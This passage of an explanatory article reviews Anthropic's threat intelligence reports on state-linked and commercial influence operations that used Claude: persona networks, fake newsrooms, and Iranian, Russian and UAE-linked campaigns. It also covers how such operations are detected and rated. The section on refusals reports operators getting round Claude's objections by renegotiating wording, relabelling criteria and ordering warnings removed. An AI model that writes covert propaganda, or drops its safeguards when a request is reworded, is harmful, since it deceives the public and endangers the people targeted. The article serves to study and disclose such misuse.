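# Anthropic's threat intelligence reports on influence operations that used Claude

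## What the reports are and what Anthropic can see

Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, has a threat intelligence team that looks for people misusing the model and bans them. Since April 2025, the company has published four reports on the team's findings. Most of the cases involve hacking or fraud, but two of the reports also describe influence operations. The earliest describes one, a commercial network of more than a hundred fake political accounts. The latest describes nine, four of which Anthropic tied to the Russian, Iranian or Emirati state. These ten cases bear on the open question of whether AI makes state-linked propaganda more sophisticated or more effective, or mostly makes it cheaper.

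An influence operation is an effort to shape public opinion by deception, usually while hiding who is behind it. The longer definition in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the latest of the four reports, covers attempts to "deceive, distort, or covertly influence" what people believe or do. Anthropic's example is a hundred accounts that pose as ordinary citizens and push one political view for a week. This would be an influence operation even if every post were accurate, because the citizens do not exist. Investigators use the word "persona" for the made-up person behind a fake account, who has a biography, views and a voice.

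Some governments and parties run influence operations themselves. Others buy them from private firms, an arrangement called influence-as-a-service. The client gets skills it lacks, plus deniability. This makes attribution (judging who ran or paid for an operation) much harder, because tracing the accounts to the firm does not identify the client.

### Fake accounts for hire before chatbots

Contractors were selling influence operations before Claude existed. In 2022 reporters from Radio France, TheMarker and Haaretz posed as intermediaries for a client who wanted an African election delayed, and heard sales pitches from a group of Israeli contractors calling themselves Team Jorge. *Team Jorge* (Andrzejewski, 2023) reported the findings for Forbidden Stories, a consortium that continues the work of murdered and threatened journalists. "Jorge" was Tal Hanan, a former explosives specialist in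 the Israeli special forces, who denied any wrongdoing.

Besides hacked email accounts, Hanan was selling a software platform called AIMS (Advanced Impact Media Solutions). It had more than 30,000 automated fake profiles with working accounts on Facebook, Twitter, Instagram and Amazon. As early as 2017, he had pitched Cambridge Analytica, the British political consultancy, a "semi-auto" system for creating and deploying such profiles.

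The 30,000 figure comes from a sales demonstration, so it deserves some caution. The reporters' own count is smaller but more reliable. They asked for a trial run, a false rumour that an internet-famous emu had died, and used the accounts that spread it to find others. OCCRP's *Hacks, Bots and Blackmail* says they traced over 1,700 Twitter accounts to 21 campaigns, which had produced tens of thousands of tweets. This count is a minimum and covers only one platform.

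At a meeting in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, the group also demonstrated a text generator. An operator typed in a few keywords, picked a tone, and twelve seconds later had ten hostile tweets about the government of Chad. The tweets were poorly written. One complained of the "nepotism of president of Chad brother Déby", a phrase that more or less strings the keywords together. Hanan's brother told the reporters that one operator could run 300 profiles. The price for a presidential campaign was 15 million euros, or 6 million for a rush job.

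Mass account management and crude automatic drafting were both on sale before anyone could have used Claude for them, though Team Jorge's text visibly lacked fluency. OCCRP cites an Oxford University project that identified 65 firms openly offering influence services to governments. Any claim about uplift, meaning what an actor can do with AI beyond what it could do without it, has to use these existing services as the baseline.

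### The four reports

Anthropic published *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* on 23 April 2025, though its title gives the date as March 2025. Its four case studies cover an influence-as-a-service network, a tool for trying leaked passwords on security cameras, a recruitment scam and a novice writing malware. Anthropic called the influence network the most novel of the four.

Anthropic's August 2025 *Threat Intelligence Report* is about crime. A hacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. North Korean operatives relied on Claude to get and keep remote jobs at Western technology companies, and a seller in Britain with little technical skill offered AI-written ransomware for $400 to $1,200.

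Some press coverage wrongly said that the report covered influence campaigns. Sriram wrote in a Reuters story, *Anthropic Thwarts Hacker Attempts to Misuse Claude AI for Cybercrime*, that the report described "efforts to script influence campaigns by generating persuasive posts at scale". Aimuengheuwa (2025) put the claim in a headline, *Anthropic Blocks Cybercriminals Exploiting Claude for Phishing, Ransomware and Influence Operations*. The report contains ten case studies, all about hacking, malware or fraud. The closest to an influence campaign is a Telegram bot, with more than 10,000 monthly users, that wrote emotionally fluent messages for romance scammers. This was persuasion at scale, but its purpose was to get the victims' money. Anthropic's web summary of the report doesn't mention influence campaigns either.

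*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) covers a single hacking campaign against roughly 30 organisations. The attackers got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, with people approving the major steps. The company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but by September 2026 it had softened this slightly to "suspected state-sponsored", so it is worth checking how firmly each attribution is worded.

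Anthropic released the latest report on 10 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas from cyberattacks to weapons development. Each group has a label such as GTG-04001. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's term for an actor it has caught abusing AI.

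The reports describe one influence case in early 2025 and nine in 2026. This may reflect a steep rise, but the reports cannot establish one because Anthropic selected which cases to include. It chose those in the first report because they illustrated emerging trends, and it describes those in the latest as its "most notable and novel." It does not say how many other influence operations it found, and it cannot count those it missed.

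### How Anthropic finds an operation

The first layer is automatic. Classifiers, programs trained to sort text into categories, check what users ask for and what Claude answers, either before the answer goes out or afterwards. Automated checks can also ban accounts before anyone types a prompt. In one case in the August report, they banned two of four accounts linked to a North Korean malware campaign this way, and the group abandoned the other two.

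Checking messages one at a time works better for some harms than others. A request for instructions to build a weapon is alarming by itself, but a press officer might routinely ask for a short, chatty post supporting an energy minister. An influence operation becomes apparent only across many such requests, each for a post in a different invented voice. Anthropic describes the same difficulty in its November hacking case, where the attackers split their work into tasks that each looked legitimate on its own.

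Anthropic has two tools for finding patterns across many conversations. Clio groups similar conversations and has a model describe each group, so that analysts can see what people are using Claude for without reading every chat. In hierarchical summarisation, a model summarises single exchanges, then summarises the summaries, until an investigator has a short account of what a user has been doing overall. In the first report, Anthropic says both tools and the classifiers helped it detect and investigate the cases, but it doesn't say which method detected which case.

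Anthropic also has human investigators, whose work it calls a "safety net" for harms that its standard detection does not catch. They search for suspicious activity on their own initiative, which is how they found a Chinese group attacking Vietnamese infrastructure, and they follow up leads from outside. Of the nine influence operations in the September 2026 report, Anthropic found seven through its own detection systems and investigations. The other two began with tips from outsiders, who cannot see Claude conversations. One tip came from the research groups INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, and the other came from OpenAI, which had noticed repeat offenders on its own service.

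When Anthropic identifies an operation, it bans the accounts and builds new ways to detect the behaviour it saw. In most cases it also shares identifying details, such as web domains and account names, with other companies.

### Seeing the workshop but not the audience

A social media company usually sees an influence operation only once it is running. It can see when the accounts appeared, what they post, who follows them and who replies, but not the instructions behind them. Anthropic is in nearly the opposite position. The people running an operation use Claude to plan the campaign, pick targets and write the material, so Anthropic can read their instructions, including instructions to hide a sponsor. Users also give themselves away by naming an employer or pasting in an internal document. These conversations are unusually direct evidence of intent, and Anthropic can see them before the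 public has seen anything.

Anthropic writes that its visibility ends once an operation is live. From activity on Claude alone, it cannot tell whether anyone posted a draft, how much an editor changed it, or whether any real person read it. It also cannot see work that the same people did by hand or with another company's model. To follow the material further, its investigators search the open web for matching text and rely on data from other companies and on published reporting, the same sources available to many outside researchers.

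Anthropic reports that most of the content it found drew little or no authentic engagement, and that it stopped several operations before they could build an audience. An operation that loses its accounts while still drafting content will have a small audience however good its propaganda is. The low reach described in these reports is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that AI-written propaganda fails.

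### The Breakout Scale

Anthropic uses the Breakout Scale to rate how far each operation got, as OpenAI does in its own reports on misuse. Ben Nimmo, an investigator of influence operations, proposed the scale in 2020 in *The Breakout Scale*, published by Brookings. He explained it at more length in an essay in *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators* (Smith, Bateman and Jackson, 2022), a handbook from the Carnegie Endowment.

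The scale is based on how many platforms the content is on and how many communities it reaches. A community is a self-defined group of like-minded people, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper, who get their news or other content from a common source. "Platform" is used broadly and includes newspapers, broadcasters and the public statements of celebrities.

| Category | How far the content has spread | One of Nimmo's examples |
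|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Twitter bots that retweet only each other |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forgeries on over 300 sites and forums to almost no response |
| Three | Several communities on each of several platforms | The pro-Chinese network Spamouflage in late 2020, when influencers in four places picked up its posts |
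| Four | Uncritical coverage in mainstream media | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets from Russian trolls |
| Five | Amplification by a celebrity or politician | The musician Roger Waters repeating a false claim about Syrian rescue workers |
| Six | A direct effect on policy, diplomacy or events, or a credible risk of one | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event that an influence operation had staged |

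An operation leaves Category One only when its content spreads to another platform or a different community, and it reaches Category Three when the content does both. Size alone does not move an operation up, so a partisan Facebook page with thousands of followers stays in Category One if its posts reach only people who already agree.

Beyond that point, the operators depend on other people. An operation reaches Category Four when a journalist repeats its material, even without endorsing it, to readers who may not use social media. Nimmo ranks celebrities above journalists because a candidate's remark sets off coverage in many outlets at once and a pop star reaches people who do not follow the news. He treats Category Three as a tipping point and suggests that investigators who find an operation there warn the platforms before the public, since publicity could itself push the operation into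 Category Four.

Operations can skip categories. Secondary Infektion was normally in Category Two, but it jumped to Category Five when, shortly before a general election, the British opposition leader Jeremy Corbyn held up documents it had planted online. A long campaign is best rated as a series of moments, each with its own category, and investigators should revise a rating when new evidence comes in. The threshold for Category Six, the top category, has also risen slightly. In the 2020 version any call for violence was enough, but in the later essay Nimmo requires a specific and believable threat.

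Nimmo says explicitly that the scale measures potential impact. An operation that nobody sees has failed, but one that many people see may not have changed anyone's mind. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 paper, finds the scale appropriate for campaigns that seek to go viral but points to its limits for other operations. A false dossier written for one minister could succeed even if nobody else read it. A state broadcaster already has a mass audience, which a network of fake accounts would reach only if a journalist carelessly repeated its claims.

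## The March 2025 case: a hundred personas run for paying clients

In March 2025 Anthropic caught a customer using Claude to run more than a hundred fake accounts on X and Facebook. The operator, apparently a business, served several clients at once, all outside the United States, and kept a separate set of political messages for each. Claude wrote the accounts' comments and decided which other users' posts they should react to, and how.

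Anthropic summarised the case on its website and published the details in a separate study by Ken Lebedev, Alex Moix and Jacob Klein, *Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks Across Platforms*. The details here about the persona records, the clients' themes and the accounts' replies to people who suspected them of being bots come from The Hacker News' article on that study, *Claude AI Exploited to Operate 100+ Fake Political Personas* (2025).

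### One post, step by step

Each persona had a record in JSON, a labelled plain-text format that programs can read and update. The record held the persona's traits, its past dealings with other users and the themes it was meant to promote. A language model called by a program in this way keeps no information between calls, so the program has to include the relevant background in every call. The records kept each persona's opinions consistent across both platforms for months and let the operator update many accounts at once.

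Suppose, as an invented example, that a client wants Europeans to see the United Arab Emirates as a good place for business. One of the personas used for this is "Luc", a political moderate who owns a small removals firm in Lille. A real user, a baker in Lyon, posts that she has lost two days to new packaging forms.

The operator's software passes her post to Claude along with Luc's record. Claude then chooses whether Luc should like, share, comment on or ignore the post. Luc might have ignored a post about her holiday, but her complaint about paperwork suits the client, so Claude chooses to comment. It writes in French, in the voice of a tired small businessman. Luc sympathises, then mentions a cousin who registered a company in Dubai in an afternoon.

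When Luc needs a picture of his van, Claude writes a description for an image generator, because it cannot make images itself, and then judges the result. The operation used two popular generators. The software adds the exchange to Luc's record, so his replies can refer to it if the baker turns up again next week.

Claude chose actions for each account, in pursuit of political objectives that matched the clients' interests. Anthropic called Claude an "orchestrator", though the model did not run the whole campaign, and describes this kind of use as semi-autonomous.

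### Why the choice of action was new

Anthropic called the use of Claude to decide when accounts should comment, like or share "especially novel". Machine-written propaganda was already familiar. Team Jorge had demonstrated a crude version in 2022, and AFP's *Fake X accounts promote COP hosts UAE, Azerbaijan* (2024) described an AI-powered network of more than 2,300 active accounts posting in a dozen languages, much larger than this network of a hundred.

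Fake accounts can often be recognized by what they reply to. Transformer's *Is the UAE running an AI influence campaign?* found bot-like accounts on X that brought up the UAE in unrelated conversations. One of them, "James Thomson", praised the country's record of attracting talent under a post about senior staff leaving OpenAI. A person reading that thread would have seen that the remark was out of place, but paying people to read every thread is expensive, and a program that reacts to keywords will misread many of them. The operator in Anthropic's case had Claude read the threads, and Claude could choose not to respond, as real users do with most of what they see.

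So the new part is that Claude did the work. Anthropic's summary includes no measure of how well Claude did it, no comparison with a keyword rule or a human operator, and no figure for how often Claude chose to ignore a post. It is also new only as far as Anthropic could tell, since another operator could have done the same thing earlier with a different company's model.

### What the clients wanted said

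Anthropic identified at least four campaigns, according to The Hacker News. Some accounts promoted the UAE as a better place to do business and criticised European regulation. Accounts also posted about energy security for European audiences and about cultural identity for Iranian ones. Others supported Albanian figures, attacked opposition figures in a European country that the article does not identify, or promoted development projects and politicians in Kenya. Paid influence operations had probably targeted Kenya before, as OCCRP had reported that Team Jorge appeared to have meddled in its 2022 presidential election.

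This mixture is good evidence that the operator was a business. It is hard to think of one government that would care about Albanian politicians, Kenyan development projects and Iranian cultural identity, but a firm with several unrelated customers would easily explain the mixture.

Few of these themes would look suspicious in a single post. Many real people think European regulation is too heavy or worry about where their gas comes from, so a moderator who checked each comment for false claims might have found nothing to remove.

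### Moderate opinions and long-lived accounts

The operator does not seem to have wanted viral posts. Anthropic says the operator promoted moderate political views and aimed for sustained engagement over a long period. There is an obvious commercial reason to work this way, though Anthropic's summary doesn't state it. Viral posts lead some readers to look at the account behind them. An account that has chatted harmlessly for a year attracts less scrutiny, and the firm may be able to use it again for another client.

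Christine Dugoin-Clement, a researcher at IAE Paris-Sorbonne, gave AFP a related explanation for why profiles in the 2024 network posed as farmers, environmental activists and football fans. She said the aim was to make an account look legitimate, so that real people with their own audiences might share its posts.

The operator also instructed the accounts to respond with humour and sarcasm when other users accused them of being bots. Two of the accounts that Transformer found had handled this badly. When asked whether they were human, they gave nearly the same answer, that they were real people, passionate about AI and not paid to post. The matching denials were more suspicious than no denial would have been. A joke gives the accuser nothing to check, and many real people would also respond with one.

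Campaigns like this are hard to rate on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far content spreads. A persona could spend six months becoming a familiar name in a local Facebook group without any of its posts leaving the group. The case study therefore called for additional measures "centered around relationship building and community integration". *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* quotes this suggestion and builds on it. It proposes a framework that covers community integration, one-to-one exchanges between people and AI, and the information inside models.

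Such measures would need evidence that Anthropic has not published for this case, such as how often the same real users returned to talk to a persona, or whether group members treated it as one of their own. Without that evidence, the idea that patient, moderate accounts persuade better than loud ones is only a plausible theory. The operator may have believed it, or may have just found it easy to sell to clients.

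### What "tens of thousands" counts

Anthropic's main figure for reach is that the personas engaged with tens of thousands of authentic accounts. This is the number of real accounts the personas approached, and it doesn't measure how many people answered, followed a persona or changed their minds. If a persona liked someone's post, that person could count towards the total even if they never noticed.

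The figure is also modest when spread over a hundred accounts. If the total was 30,000, each persona interacted with about 300 real accounts, which it could do in a month by liking ten strangers' posts a day. Anthropic does not explain in its summary how it reached this number, which may partly reflect actions that Claude chose but nobody confirmed on the platforms.

The only result Anthropic reports about the audience is that no content went viral. The operator wasn't trying to go viral, so this is weak evidence that the operation failed and no evidence that it succeeded.

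Still, the operation was live, and Anthropic reported that it had contact with real users. Some later descriptions obscure this. *Incident 1054* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, covers all four cases from Anthropic's first report and states that the company "could not confirm downstream deployment". That is true only of the other three cases.

### No named operator, client or state

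Anthropic did not publicly name the firm or any of its clients. It wrote that the narratives were consistent with what it would expect from state-affiliated campaigns, but that it had not confirmed state involvement.

The work could be "consistent with" a state client even if no state ordered it. A government might pay for posts that praise the UAE's business climate, but so might an investment fund, or a consultancy that helps Europeans set up companies in Dubai. A politician's own campaign could have ordered the Kenyan or Albanian messages. To tie the work to a state, investigators would need evidence that these other buyers would be unlikely to leave behind, such as a payment, an internal document or a named official. Anthropic's summary mentions no such evidence.

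In 2024, journalists had also found networks of fake accounts that praised the UAE, but no published evidence connects them to the network that Anthropic found. One account in AFP's investigation told disappointed French people to consider the Emirates, "where business conditions are really attractive". Another, found by Transformer, contrasted the country's stability with Britain's "regulatory uncertainty". Both messages would have fitted the Claude operator's brief. AFP could not establish who was behind the network it investigated, and the Emirati authorities did not immediately answer its questions. The messages may be similar because one client hired several firms or because several clients wanted to promote the same view.

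No one seems to have publicly identified who was behind the network since. In 2026 the AI Incident Database still listed those responsible only in general terms, such as "influence-as-a-service operators". Anthropic's September 2026 threat intelligence report describes the network as Anthropic's first commercial case, without naming anyone. The report attributes a different operation to UAE government officials with high confidence, but that operation concerned the Muslim Brotherhood and the war in Sudan, and Anthropic draws no link between the two.

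### The missing indicators

Outsiders had little chance of settling the question themselves, because Anthropic's report offered screenshots and sample content for the influence network but did not identify its social media accounts. Thomas Roccia, a security researcher, criticised this in *Why Prompts Are the New IOCs You Didn’t See Coming!* (2025), a blog post archived by the AI Incident Database. IOCs, or indicators of compromise, are traces such as web domains, IP addresses or account names that defenders can search for in their own systems. Roccia found the report "super interesting" but pointed out that it contained no indicators. He also wanted to see the operators' prompts, which he considered very important.

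His criticism about the accounts seems right. A list of even twenty would have let researchers see who followed them, whether real people replied, and which other accounts behaved the same way. Reporters had traced Team Jorge's accounts this way. A list would also have helped X and Facebook remove the fake accounts, which stay up after Anthropic bans the operator from Claude. Anthropic didn't say in its summary whether it gave the platforms a list.

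The case for publishing the prompts is weaker. Defenders could use them to recognise similar requests, but working instructions for running a hundred personas would be at least as useful to another firm that wanted to do the same.

Anthropic has since changed its practice, though not necessarily because of Roccia's complaint. The September 2026 report gives indicators for many of its cases. For one later commercial network, it lists a sample of the fake news sites with their matching X accounts and a technical identifier that ties the sites to a single operator, and says the full list is available separately. For the influence cases, it quotes short phrases from the operators' instructions and otherwise describes what they asked for.

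In *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, Martin (2026) noted that security teams can use these indicators and contrasted the report with similar ones from OpenAI. The indicators cover the newer cases, but the hundred or so accounts from March 2025 remain unnamed.

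## The nine operations reported in September 2026

Anthropic did not say who was behind the March 2025 network. In September 2026 it named two companies, three Iranian institutions and a Russian influence organisation, and it tied another operation to officials of the United Arab Emirates. But it has not confirmed a client in any of the commercial cases.

| Label | Who ran it, according to Anthropic | Main audience | Link to a government |
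|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-54002 | LKM Company, a French advertising agency | United States, Brazil, France, Democratic Republic of Congo | No evidence of one |
| GTG-84005 | BBS Bilisim, a Turkish technology company, which denies it | Malaysia | None established |
| GTG-04001 | A Russian speaker working for the organisation Politology | Central African Republic | Directed by the Russian state |
| GTG-24015 | Four people supplying Russian state media | Moldova, Latin America, Africa, RT's global viewers | Worked in or for state media |
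| GTG-34001 | People at three Iranian propaganda institutions | Iran and abroad | Worked within or for state bodies |
| GTG-84002 | One person with links to UAE officials | Social media users, the UN, European politicians | Directed by the UAE, with high confidence |
| GTG-54006 | One person in Gaibandha District, Bangladesh | Rural Bangladesh | No evidence of one |
| GTG-84006 | People linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group | Iranians at home and abroad | None; the group opposes the government |
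| GTG-54004 | An unidentified Kenyan marketer | Kenya | No evidence of one |

### Two companies selling to clients

LKM's operation ran about 70 websites that posed as local newsrooms and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Claude wrote some of the articles from scratch. It rewrote others from real journalists' articles, slanting each rewrite to suit a particular country and political side.

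The operators could put the same article through this process twice, with opposite slants. To take an invented example, a report that a city is raising bus fares might become a story about wasteful spending on one site and about neglected public services on another. The operators also had Claude add politics to stories that had none, and they published articles under the names of invented journalists. Claude returned every article in a fixed format, which let software publish it automatically, and included links to other pages on the same site, which helped the site rise in search results.

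Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts promoted the articles. The sites looked independent, but Anthropic traced their shared hosting to a single operator account. On 11 September 2025, sites in the network published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another.

Anthropic suspects that at least one customer had a stake in the conflict between those two countries. It counted 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, most of them supportive of its government. They made up less than 4 percent of the total, which is weak evidence on its own because the network was aimed at six continents. Most of the fake personas that followed the network's X accounts in the first few weeks had ties to the country, which is stronger evidence. LKM does not appear to have responded publicly.

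Anthropic reports that BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a company based in Istanbul, sold access to a platform for manipulating elections, mainly in Malaysia. The operators built the platform with Claude's help and loaded it with census data and millions of voter records. It could then profile voters in each of Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies and target their divisions over race, religion and royalty.

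The platform also managed about a thousand fake X accounts, and its control panel let users set the number of artificial views for each target. A fake news site, Malaysia Pulse, published rewritten Malaysian reporting alongside articles from Russian and Chinese state media, all without attribution. The operators also produced dossiers of false allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. When Claude looked into claims about named people, it found no evidence to support them.

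One request was for a million artificial views on the Malaysian prime minister's account. The views would have helped him, but Anthropic does not say who wanted them. A client might have ordered them, or a salesman might have been preparing a demonstration.

BBS denied any involvement on 11 September, according to Malaysiakini's *Istanbul tech firm rejects claims it abused Claude AI to sway M'sian* (2026). The company said it was checking whether someone, possibly a person once associated with it, had used its name or digital assets without its knowledge. It promised to file a criminal complaint once it had initial findings. Anthropic describes "clear links" to BBS in its case study. Both accounts could be partly right, since a former employee could leave the same technical traces as the company, but Anthropic does not discuss this possibility there.

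Malaysia's own inquiry has stalled. In early November the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission was asking Anthropic for more information, according to The Star's *MCMC quizzing Anthropic on voter manipulation claim, says Fahmi* (2026). *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response* (Morden, 2026) reports that on 23 November the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, told parliament that the commission was still waiting for an answer and had no new information. The commission is in an awkward position because the operators had sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, which is the commission itself. Anthropic found no evidence that they got one.

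### A radio station in the Central African Republic

Radio Lengo Songo broadcasts from Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, and sounds like a local station. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, created and funded it in 2017, according to research by All Eyes on Wagner that Anthropic cites. Anthropic found that a Russian speaker in Bangui used Claude every day to produce the station's material. This person chose the topics and supplied the talking points, which were mostly pro-Russian and anti-French. Claude turned them into scripts, briefings and social media posts.

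The operator also used Claude to draft job descriptions, a dismissal procedure and employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent." The operator then had Claude score journalists' articles against partly political criteria and recommend whom to keep and whom to fire. Anthropic does not say whether anyone lost a job because of this. The operator also tracked opposition politicians and forged documents in the names of the gendarmerie and the defence ministry.

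Anthropic calls this a Russian state-directed operation. It assesses that the operator was the local media coordinator for Politology, once Wagner's influence branch, and that Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, took control of Politology in late 2023. Leaked documents provide separate evidence of the SVR's role. They show the SVR running and funding Politology after the death of Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin. All Eyes on Wagner and several media partners began publishing stories based on the documents in February 2026.

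All Eyes on Wagner also obtained invoices from April and May 2026 for basic ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions, which cost a little over €20 a month each. The email addresses on them led to Artur Tevosyan, whom the group identifies as Politology's coordinator in the Central African Republic. One ChatGPT invoice carried the name of a man who had worked at the French embassy in Bangui. Radio Lengo Songo and other outlets connected to Politology had run a smear campaign against him.

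Tevosyan is probably the operator that Anthropic describes, because the organisation, country and job all match, but neither source establishes this. Anthropic says that a tip from All Eyes on Wagner and its partner INPACT prompted its review, and that their reporting confirmed the identities of the people involved, but it never names the operator. When All Eyes on Wagner published its findings, Anthropic had told the group only that it was investigating the account.

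OpenAI linked the invoices to a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, which it suspended. The activity it described was much more mundane than what Anthropic described. The accounts were mostly used to translate and summarise press reviews about the country, and for some research in public sources. All Eyes on Wagner points out that requests like these would not immediately trigger a safeguard.

### Claude as a sub-editor for Russian state media

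The four accounts in GTG-24015 belonged to people whose work went to established Russian outlets with their own editors and audiences. Anthropic compares Claude's role to that of a sub-editor, who rewrites and tidies copy before publication.

A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of Russia's Sputnik news network, used Claude to turn Moldovan and Romanian news stories, polling data and opposition politicians' posts into articles in Russian. The articles appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency. Other outlets then repeated them, so one story seemed to have several independent sources. Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, the same user helped spread fabricated and defamatory claims about the president, Maia Sandu. Anthropic does not say that Claude invented these claims.

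A contractor used Claude to write in Latin American Spanish for Sputnik's Spanish service and for a Telegram channel that passed as independent. An employee of a state-owned outlet used Claude for headlines, captions and voiceover scripts, drawing on Russian newswires, the SVR and the defence ministry. At least one of these texts aired.

Anthropic has high confidence that the users passed their work to state media, which then published it. Some of the evidence is easy to check, such as a post on Sputnik Africa's X account that matched Claude's text exactly. The evidence does not show that a government office ordered any particular story, although someone who writes for a state broadcaster may not need such orders.

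### Planning documents for three Iranian institutions

Much of the Iranian material was intended for officials. Anthropic found three accounts, each operated within or on behalf of a different state institution: the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which belongs to the culture ministry; a regional Islamic Propaganda Office, which ran a "cognitive warfare" room from a seminary in Mashhad; and the Bina Cultural Observatory.

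Their users had Claude write doctrine manuals, sets of personas, lists of people to target and schedules for spreading posts. For the ministry's organisation, Claude helped prepare a nine-part plan for influence abroad and arrangements for the Supreme Leader's funeral. One of the organisation's users explained that the job of cultural attachés was "not to be the narrator, but the director" of the stories they spread. This meant making the state's messages appear to come from foreign writers or ordinary citizens.

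Claude also turned government intelligence bulletins into posts in Farsi, Arabic, Urdu, Malay, Spanish and English. Some of the content attacked Bahá'ís, a persecuted religious minority. During the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel, one campaign attributed false claims to Western research institutes such as RAND and Brookings. People still did a lot of the work. In the Mashhad group's "content factory," dozens of activists repackaged the security services' public reports under personas with no visible link to those services.

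Anthropic does not offer Claude in Iran, and the users took steps to hide their location. But they repeatedly told Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what their jobs were. Their documents carried official branding, and Anthropic found public sources that confirmed several of the roles. Anthropic states no confidence level for this attribution, but it describes more of its evidence than it does for the UAE case.

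### The operation tied to UAE officials

A single user ran GTG-84002 through a version of Claude called "Deadshot," hosted on a private platform. Deadshot's standing instructions described a campaign to "dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally." The Brotherhood is an Islamist movement with branches in many countries.

The user managed about 300 fake influencer accounts and a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss group. The front published human-rights reports that the state had written. Claude also helped compile files on 18 members of the European Parliament, on journalists, and on UN experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan.

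The user also had Claude ghost-write testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council. Neither speech was to mention the UAE. The operation used the name of a real Sudanese human rights organisation so that the speakers would seem to be independent local witnesses.

It is unclear whether anyone gave these speeches. In its overview of trends, Anthropic mentions ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session," which seems to refer to this case. But in the case study, it says it cannot confirm that any of the testimony reached its intended audience. The case study's more cautious account is safer to rely on.

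Anthropic links the operation to UAE government officials with high confidence. Its main published evidence is that the standing instructions named senior officials as intended recipients, and that several documents were ready for delivery to them. It also found that the user paid for the network of fake accounts. A consultant hoping to impress the government could have written the same instructions, so the published evidence does not fully explain the high confidence. Anthropic may have more evidence that it has not released.

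### Bangladesh, Kenya and the Iranian exiles

In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce false stories in Bengali that favoured the Awami League, a party out of power since 2024. Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or paid for the work.

The Kenyan operator asked Claude for batches of 50 tweets that praised the energy minister or predicted that the opposition would split, and used the same template to advertise shops. Anthropic thinks the campaign was plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition.

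The MEK case involved at least four people who worked for the group's official media. They had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, then pose as him in live conversations with his contacts. Anthropic thinks the operation was probably directed centrally but could not verify how much control the leadership had.

### What changed since March 2025

The hundred-persona network already used lasting records, but each described a single character. Files from the 2026 operations also set out the aims and rules of whole campaigns. The UAE-linked user gave Claude instructions with the same mission across hundreds of sessions. In the MEK operation, a shared AI agent kept lists of banned words, approved sources and rules for managing accounts. One member added the group's founding doctrine for the others to use.

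This makes it easier for many people to work on one operation. Anthropic notes that people producing content from a central set of files did not need to coordinate or even know one another. The files are also a liability for the operators, because an investigator who finds one can read the campaign's purpose in the operators' own words and, in the UAE case, the names of its intended readers.

In March 2025, Claude was supporting a network of invented people. By 2026, it was also editing copy for Russian state media newsrooms and writing documents for Iranian ministries, and much of what it did there resembled ordinary office work.

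Anthropic described Claude deciding which posts a persona should like, share or ignore in the earlier case, but not in any of the nine new ones. The closest equivalent is the MEK's impersonation of the activist, in which Claude carried on conversations. In several other cases, people had decided on the message before using Claude. The Kenyan operator brought topics and existing drafts, and most of the planning in the Central African Republic took place before anyone opened Claude.

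### Where Claude refused

Anthropic describes outright refusals in two of the nine cases. In the Central African Republic case, the operator wanted to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, and Claude refused. The operator switched to a version that relied on anonymous sources, and Anthropic does not say whether that version named anyone. This was the request most likely to get someone arrested or killed, so the refusal mattered even if it only slowed the operator down.

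Claude was less successful at stopping the Malaysian platform. It recognised one dossier as material for political defamation and refused or partly refused several requests, but the operators negotiated over the wording and kept building towards the same capability.

In other cases, Claude raised a concern without stopping the work. It pointed out that the criteria for scoring Central African journalists were politically weighted, and the operator relabelled the criteria and carried on. When Claude marked claims as unverified for a user connected to Russian state media, the user told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed.

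Anthropic mentions no refusals in the other six cases, though it may not have listed every refusal. The lack of any reported refusal is most surprising in the Bangladesh case, where the operator called the output "fake news."

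## Whether Claude made state-linked campaigns more capable or more effective

Anthropic describes the operations it found after March 2025 as "larger, more sophisticated" than the commercial network it reported first. An operation might be more sophisticated because each person in it produces more, because it is better organised, or because it has more effect on its audience. The evidence for these three claims is very uneven, because someone who can read Claude conversations can count articles and inspect planning documents, but would have to study the audience to measure any effect on it.

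These are also claims about uplift, so they need a baseline without Claude. In the hacking part of its report, Anthropic says it assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth. It offers no such measurement for the influence cases. It says the people supplying Russian state media worked at a scale that would normally take "an entire team of trained editorial staff", and that the Iranian planning documents would otherwise have needed "a fully staffed program office". The investigators read the work, so these may be good estimates. But Anthropic gives no output figures for any of the nine operations before they adopted Claude, or for a similar operation that never used it.

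### More output per person

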